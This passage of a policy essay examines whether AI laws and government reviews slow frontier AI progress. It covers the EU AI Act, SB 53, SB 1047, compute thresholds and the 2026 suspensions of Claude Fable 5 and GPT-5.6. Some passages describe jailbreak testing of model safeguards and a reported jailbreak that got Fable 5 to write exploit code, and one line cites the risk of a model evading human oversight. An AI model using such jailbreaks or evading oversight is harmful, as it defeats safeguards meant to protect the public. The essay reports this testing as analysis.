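Given these limits, who bears the burden of proof can decide the argument. Most of the existing debate is about proof of AI's dangers. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules to wait until researchers understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks.

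Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and the worst ones may have no precedent. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also note that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument.

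A substantive rule limits what developers may do with a system. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone such a rule. A process rule governs how developers go about their work, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information. They list fifteen goals for these rules. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, the EU fully met nine goals and the United States one.

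Two of the goals would help researchers measure a slowdown. One would require developers to register frontier systems whether or not they planned to release them, and the other would require them to document their computing resources. Investigators could then date new capabilities from the end of training instead of from release, and check whether labs had moved chips or changed their plans when a law took effect. In 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions fully required developers to report their computing resources.

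Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome items on the list. This is plausible for paperwork, but they don't measure the cost. Without that evidence, an opponent of regulation could equally argue that nobody should have to wait three years for a significant slowdown before objecting to a law. The two types of rule are also harder to separate than the argument requires. An outside risk assessment is a process rule, yet it can delay a product if the company must pass it first, as happened with Baidu's chatbot.

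## Whether the laws reach training or only release

An AI law that applies only at release doesn't cover the period when a lab is already using the model internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. In early 2026, METR estimated that the best models inside the labs were about two months ahead of the best public ones. At the frontier's usual pace, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise about 2.3 points in two months.

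### The triggers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which adds the software and tools people use to access it. Under Article 2, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also applies to companies that place a system on the market or put one "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. Article 2 doesn't mention own use for models, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act therefore excludes a lab's private use of a model.

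China's interim measures of 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The regulator's April 2023 draft also covered research and development, but the final version in July left them out. A Chinese lab that launches a public chatbot must be able to show that its training data were lawful, but the measures do not apply to a model it keeps to itself.

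California's SB 53 applies earlier. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, more than a set amount of computing power. The company must publish a report on each model later, when it deploys the model, meaning that it gives a third party access. Access for testing does not count, so METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have triggered that duty.

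New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses California's size criteria and puts duties only on developers, according to CSIS. The first version required outside evaluation of models, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it in SB 315. An outside evaluation delays a lab only if the lab has to wait for the result. CSIS classes SB 315 with the light-touch laws, which suggests that labs do not need an evaluator's permission to train a model.

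### The AI Act during training

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. The European Commission repeats this in its public guidance. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason.

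Read alone, these exclusions put training outside the Act. However, *Article 52* requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. A lab knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so the notice may be due before training ends, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The company has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it can argue that the model is not a systemic risk. *Article 52* does not require the company to hold off training until the Commission answers.

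The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's development as one lifecycle, with duties that start when the pretraining run begins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Further work on the model by the same company, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

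The exclusion and the lifecycle duties can be reconciled if the duties depend on whether the model eventually reaches the EU market. A lab that plans to sell a model in Europe has to consider its risks from the start of training, while a lab that never sells it there can rely on the exclusion. On this reading, the lifecycle also includes a company's internal use of an early version of a model that it later releases in Europe. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

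Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept more specific duties during development. Measures 1.2 and 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, require them to assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. A lab can test a saved copy of the model while training continues, so the assessment itself need not delay training. The measures could stop a training run, but only if the company found the risks unacceptable by its own criteria.

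Under the Code, a signatory's report on a model must also describe the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The Commission can therefore learn something about how much AI speeds up research inside a lab, but mainly through models the lab intends to sell in Europe.

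### California's rules on internal use

Under SB 53, a large developer's published safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

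These summaries are confidential, so the public and rival labs can't see what a company reports about its unreleased models. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, legislators also removed the assessments of internal risk from the public disclosures and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework. If the company has promised to pause internal use when a model reaches some level of danger, breaking that promise would violate the law. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement could therefore slow a company only if it had already committed to slowing down and left that commitment in place.

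### SB 1047 and duties before training

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, as a stricter version of SB 53. It would have covered very large models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft of the model and the ability to shut it down, even during training.

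The bill also set duties for the finished model. Before using it for anything except training or evaluating that same model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. These duties covered internal use as well as release. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities.

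OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown duty would discourage open-source development because developers would fear liability for models that others had modified. The final version addressed part of her objection by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control.

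The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it asked large labs to do safety testing they had already promised to do. He also pointed out that leaving California would not exempt them, because the bill covered companies that did business in the state wherever they were based. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, supported the bill throughout.

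In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models would miss small, dangerous ones, and warned that it might curtail useful innovation. European experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Neither side offered a measurement of how much the frontier would slow. The duties before training seem likely to cause little delay, because a lab could write the protocol and build the shutdown system while still training the previous model. The assessment before internal use is more likely to delay progress, since the lab would have to repeat it for every generation. If it stopped all research on the next model for two weeks, a 26-week generation would take 28 weeks, and growth would fall from 14 points a year to 13. Labs could keep using older models during the assessment, so the actual loss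 would be smaller, unless the assessment found an unreasonable risk that the lab could not fix quickly.

### Two hard cases

In one case, a lab trains a frontier model in the United States, never releases it, and uses it to write the code for its successor. In another, the lab releases the model to American customers but withholds it from Europe. The table assumes the lab is large enough for the state laws to cover it.

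| Law | Never released, used to write its successor | Released in the US, withheld from Europe |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No model duties if only staff outside the EU use it; disputed if staff in the EU do | No model duties, unless staff in the EU use it, which is disputed |
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, summaries of internal risk to the state, incident reports, whistleblower protection | The same, plus a public report on the model |
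| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Safety framework and incident reports, if New York follows California on internal use | Safety framework and incident reports |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Safety framework, incident reports and outside evaluation, if the duties extend to internal use | Safety framework, incident reports and outside evaluation |
| China's 2023 measures | None | None, unless the lab offers it to the public in mainland China |
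| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Would have required a safety protocol and shutdown ability before training, and an assessment before internal use | The same, with the assessment also required before release |

Whether EU law applies is most contested for unreleased models. Pistillo's main argument that it does apply is based on how labs use these models. To write code and run experiments, a model needs access to files, chips and other tools, and adding these turns it into an AI system. A lab that makes this system available to its engineers in Paris, for example, puts it into service for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a company's own model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system that it puts into service. The duties for models would then apply even if no customer ever had access.

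However, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The lab could argue that its research tool qualifies, although a tool that writes the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product. The recital's next sentence, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. A frontier model would normally count as one, which supports applying the Act.

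The Act's definition favours the lab again, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but don't let them override the articles. Pistillo accepts that the question is open. He also considers a simpler argument, that commercial use inside a company itself places a model on the market, but doubts that this fits the ordinary meaning of the words.

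The lab might instead claim the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because recital 25 separates scientific from "product-oriented" research. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, but improving a lab's training process, improving its use of chips, or writing a commercial successor would be product-oriented.

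The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science despite its huge scale, and the GDPR does not define scientific research by size. If only the purpose counts, the boundary is hard to draw, because a discovery about how networks learn can end up in the next product. Still, a lab would have trouble showing that a model had a solely scientific purpose if its engineers used it every day to build a commercial product.

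These rules apply only if there is a link to the EU. If every user is in California, the lab has neither put the system into service in the EU nor supplied the model there. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that someone uses in the EU, and Pistillo suggests that sending research results to European staff might be enough. But that provision covers systems rather than models, and most of the Act's duties on systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. A coding assistant for AI researchers would be subject to few of them.

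Withholding a model from Europe is an effective way to avoid the EU AI Act's duties on models. A lab that had planned a European release during training might already have notified the Commission and begun its risk assessments, but dropping the plan would presumably end most of its remaining duties. American state laws would still apply. California's SB 53 defines deployment as giving a third party access to the model, and it doesn't require that party to be in California.

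### Closing the internal deployment gap

One argument for regulating unreleased models is that some of the risk arises before release. A model that helps design its successor could speed up development beyond what people can oversee, and a review at the successor's release would come too late to affect the research that produced it. Pistillo also argues that it would be inconsistent for the AI Act to cover a lab's internal systems but exempt those built on general-purpose models, because it would then regulate the less capable systems and leave out the most capable.

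Opponents can answer that European legislators deliberately gave research more freedom than products. Many experiments fail, and a duty to assess each trial model could take researchers away from promising work before anyone knew whether the model was useful. Regulators would also find the duty hard to enforce, because they cannot watch a private research tool as they can a product on sale. Published reports could reveal trade secrets, although California's confidential summaries avoid much of that problem.

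The effect of closing the gap on frontier progress would depend on what the rule required. Extending California's reporting requirement to every lab would add staff work but would not make researchers wait for a new model. A rule that barred internal use until a regulator approved the model could delay each generation.

If a European rule applied only to models used in the EU, a lab could avoid it by barring its Paris staff from the unreleased model while colleagues in San Francisco kept using it. The European engineers would have to use an older model, which might slightly delay the next one if their work was important to it. Otherwise the rule would mainly move frontier research out of Europe.

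## Compute thresholds and the size of training runs

Most laws that single out frontier models identify them by training compute. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold takes on extra duties but may train a model of any size. A threshold could still slow frontier progress if developers trained smaller models to avoid those duties.

### The thresholds

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose a systemic risk, unless its developer shows otherwise.

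The American threshold is ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order set it at 10²⁶ FLOP for models, with a separate trigger for very large data centres (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act follows California's criteria.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added two lower thresholds, which are also in the table.

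| Threshold | Source | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, images or video | EU guidelines | The model normally counts as general-purpose |
| A third of the original model's compute | EU guidelines | A company that modifies another's model becomes legally responsible for the new version |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | The model normally counts as a systemic risk |
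| 10²⁶ FLOP | SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) | The model counts as a frontier model |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2023 US executive order, revoked | The developer had to report to the federal government |

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the chips. For a typical language model, the European Commission (2025) gives the formula

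C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it reads in training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters that reads 3.3 trillion tokens therefore uses about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

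The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips average half that speed, 10,000 of them reach the EU threshold in about 23 days, and 100,000 reach the US threshold in the same time.

The European Commission generally expects developers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by an AI model), unless the synthetic data are public. A lab that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used for all 100. Reinforcement learning also counts because it changes the model's weights.

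Developers can leave out of their compute totals any tests of the finished model and experiments whose only result is that researchers learn something. They can also leave out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used slightly more than the EU threshold.

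These rules make it hard to stay under the threshold by splitting a run in two. If a lab stopped at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and continued from the saved weights under a new name, it would have to count both parts. A lab could more easily stay under the threshold through distillation, by training a very large parent model, keeping it inside the company, and releasing a small model whose count leaves out the parent's training.

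A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large, so ordinary fine-tuning of an open-weight model brings no new duties.

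### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers needed a number that developers could know before releasing a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives several reasons why compute suits this purpose. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships that let them roughly predict a model's performance from its compute and data. Outsiders can check how much compute was used, perhaps with help from the companies that rent out the chips. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money.

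The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable one at present. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects on Verfassungsblog that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. This is a bigger problem for smaller companies than for the leading labs, which know how many chips they used.

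### What avoidance would look like

If thresholds changed training decisions, the clearest sign would be bunching, with unusually many models just below a threshold and few just above it. Labs might also rely more on distillation or other methods that keep the officially counted training compute low. Moving a run abroad would do little to avoid the AI Act, which covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer trains them.

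The most direct evidence would be a developer's statement that it had made a particular run smaller because of a law. General warnings are much weaker evidence. For example, when OpenAI said SB 1047 would slow innovation, it was predicting the effect of a bill that never became law.

Only developers that plan to train near a threshold have much reason to stay below it. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could get under the EU threshold by cutting its compute by about a tenth. A lab planning 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to cut 98%, which is far too much to give up just to avoid risk assessments and incident reports. Bunching just below the EU threshold would therefore mostly involve companies behind the frontier.

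A threshold is more likely to affect the frontier when it is just above the compute used to train the largest existing models. This was true of the American threshold in 2023, when GPT-4 had been trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

### What the compute estimates show

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The table lists some of the best known.

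| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 15 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46 | High precision |

Twenty-five of the 33 models have a numerical estimate of training compute. Six of these estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold, where there should be a gap if many developers were keeping their training runs below it. One of the six models is Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Its successor, Mistral Large 2, used about twice as much compute and came out in July 2024, four months after the European Parliament passed the AI Act.

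This is only weak evidence against bunching. The list starts at the threshold, so it can't show whether an unusual number of models are just below it. Epoch AI found another 22 models that are probably under the threshold but might be over it. Also, most models on the list came out before the EU's duties applied.

The compute estimates are also too imprecise to reveal a cluster of models just below the threshold. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵.

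The American threshold did not stop xAI from exceeding it. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the 2023 order, so it presumably did much of the training while the order was in force. Grok 4, released that July, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the order mainly required developers to report such runs, so one company's willingness to exceed the threshold is weak evidence of how labs would respond to heavier duties.

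Epoch AI's list also stops before 2026, when California's law took effect and the EU gained the power to fine developers. No public compute estimates have turned up for that year's closed frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Without such estimates, nobody outside the labs can test whether the thresholds affected the size of those models' training runs.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

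GPT-5 looks like a good candidate for a frontier training run that a law made smaller. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that trend. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 came out five days after the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

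Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. In late 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

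With these methods, a lab could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI could presumably have built something better by applying the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments take longer on larger models and good training tasks take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he thought GPT-4.5's weakness at coding was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

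OpenAI's total research compute was probably still growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, although these figures rely on projections that The Information reported. The smaller number for GPT-5 covers only its final training run.

The compute estimates alone can't rule out the EU threshold as a cause. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenfold cut would put its successor below 10²⁵. But OpenAI would have gained very little by staying under the threshold, because the AI Act also treats a model as a systemic risk if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, whatever its compute, and GPT-5 was the new state of the art. Caputo points out that the Commission can decide that any new OpenAI model is covered.

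The release date also suggests that OpenAI was not trying to avoid regulation. If it had released GPT-5 a week earlier, it would have had until August 2027 to comply. No American threshold was in force that summer, because the 2023 order had been revoked and SB 53 did not yet apply.

The EU doesn't count most experiments toward its compute threshold, but this is unlikely to be why OpenAI moved compute from the final run into experiments, because most of its compute in 2024 already went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI analysed. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside, but its explanation fits the facts without any role for regulation. Even if a law had made the run smaller, the resulting model was better at coding and search, so the smaller run isn't evidence of slower capability progress.

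Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because labs would learn to scale up post-training. A published compute figure for GPT-6 Astra would test that prediction.

### Why compute is becoming a weaker proxy

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI attributes this to the largest models not always being the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Meanwhile, the rate of growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index nearly doubled. A researcher who measured progress by the compute of the best models could have reported a slowdown while capability was speeding up.

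Caputo argues that frontier AI laws depend too heavily on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs produce better models. He warned in early 2025 that the supply of good text was running short. The leading models were using about 15 trillion of an estimated 300 trillion tokens worldwide. That warning now looks at least partly premature, since Anthropic's Mythos came from a much bigger training run. His argument about the laws does not depend on the warning, because capability can also come from sources that compute thresholds measure badly.

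With reinforcement learning, a lab gets more capability from each operation. If Epoch AI is right that reasoning training is worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a model pretrained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a reasoning model pretrained with 2 × 10²⁴ could be equally capable, but only the first would exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

Inference-time reasoning can let a model solve harder problems with the same weights by working through more steps before answering, and the compute for those steps is not part of its training count. Through distillation, a small model can also acquire much of a large model's skill without its developer having to count the compute used to train the large model.

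A lab could therefore avoid the duties by moving towards these methods, and still keep most of the capability. A threshold could change how labs train their models while barely affecting frontier capability.

Erben and colleagues agree that compute now predicts capability less well, but argue that the alternatives are worse for regulators who need a measure before deployment. They recommend using thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Caputo proposes that regulators also monitor data, inference compute and advances in algorithms. This would track capability more closely, but developers can't add up algorithmic advances as they can chip hours.

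### Pressure to raise the EU threshold

The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold as technology develops. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note, reports that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April, the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus left the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

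Epoch AI projects that a fixed threshold will cover many models as training runs grow. The 33 models above the EU threshold in mid-2025 were already more than Erben and colleagues recommend covering. If the EU adopted the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above it among the 25 models with a numerical compute estimate.

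## Government testing before release, and the models held back in 2026

Developers usually finish a frontier model some weeks before customers can use it. They spend part of that time testing the model and building safeguards, and some let government institutes test it too. Until 2026, American companies decided for themselves how long this took. In June of that year, the US government kept Anthropic's newest model from the public for eighteen days and OpenAI's for thirteen. This is the closest the United States has come to an experiment on whether holding a model back slows frontier progress.

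### How pre-release testing works

The developer gives testers access to the finished or nearly finished model, sometimes in one version with its safeguards and one without. Testers use the unguarded version to find out what the model could do for an attacker. They might, for example, place it in a simulated company network and see how far it gets. They then attack the guarded version to look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The developer can often fix a jailbreak without retraining the model, by improving a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The developer's own researchers can keep using the model in the meantime.

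Testing periods have varied widely. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Britain founded its AI Security Institute that year, and President Biden's executive order created a small American counterpart inside the Commerce Department, as Sanger (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. From 2024, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

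In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before its general release in July 2026. The US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

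These periods are not strictly comparable, because the GPT-4 figure includes OpenAI's own work and the METR figure covers one outside tester. Still, six months looks exceptionally long, and is about the time a model generation now takes.

Testing also uses chips and people that could have gone to research. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. That is less than a day's work for 10,000 H100s, a small fraction of a frontier training run. The staff time may matter more. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It is not publicly known how many of them would otherwise have been improving the next model. The EU AI Act already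 required developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, so part of this work may have been done to comply with it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models gave a group of agencies 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate models that exceed a threshold on the benchmark as "covered frontier models".

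Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, and accounts differ on whether that version would have been mandatory.

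The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than the 30 days news reports often describe. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, general release would come 44 days after the handover.

The order also covers only the danger from hacking. It would not apply to a model that was extraordinary at AI research but mediocre at hacking, although such a model could do more to speed up frontier progress. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define "covered" narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. All of these gaps make the order less protective, but also less likely to slow developers.

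The administration met its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had previewed it to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for it to be published. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it.

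This secrecy makes the order's effect very hard to measure. A difference-in-differences study requires data on which models the government reviewed and when. Because the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished, outsiders may have this information only if a company volunteers it. The two cases from June are more useful because the companies announced them, but both came before the framework existed.

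### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-American employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

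Researchers at Amazon had found that certain prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After reviewing the report, Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but outsiders could check its claims by repeating the test. Anthropic also said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

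The legal basis was new. The letter was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department's export office uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the office had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the office power over remote access, which suggests that the office did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

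On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the restored version is slightly less useful than the original.

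Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside them, and "a significant compute allocation", whose size it did not specify. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cited these commitments as its reason for lifting the controls and reserved the right to reimpose them. Keeping the promises under that threat is not purely voluntary, so any compute Anthropic gives the testers counts as a loss caused by regulation.

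The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch but still suspended access three days after release. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That seems right if perfect resistance to jailbreaks is impossible, as the company believes. Even under such a rule, though, a developer could continue its research for as long as it had the money.

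### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. At the government's request, it offered the new models, including the flagship Sol, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 of these organizations. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July.

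OpenAI did not need a licence in this case. It agreed to the limited preview because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", but objected to making the process permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA.

Thirteen days is best read as the longest delay the government's request could have caused. OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about how people might misuse the model as a reason for a phased release, and it planned to keep testing the safeguards during the preview. Without the request, it might still have started with a smaller group of customers.

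### What the two cases did to the frontier

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export-control letter, 12 June | Informal request, before launch on 26 June |
| Customers without access | All, until partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and of Fable 5 on 1 July | All but about 20 organizations, until 9 July |
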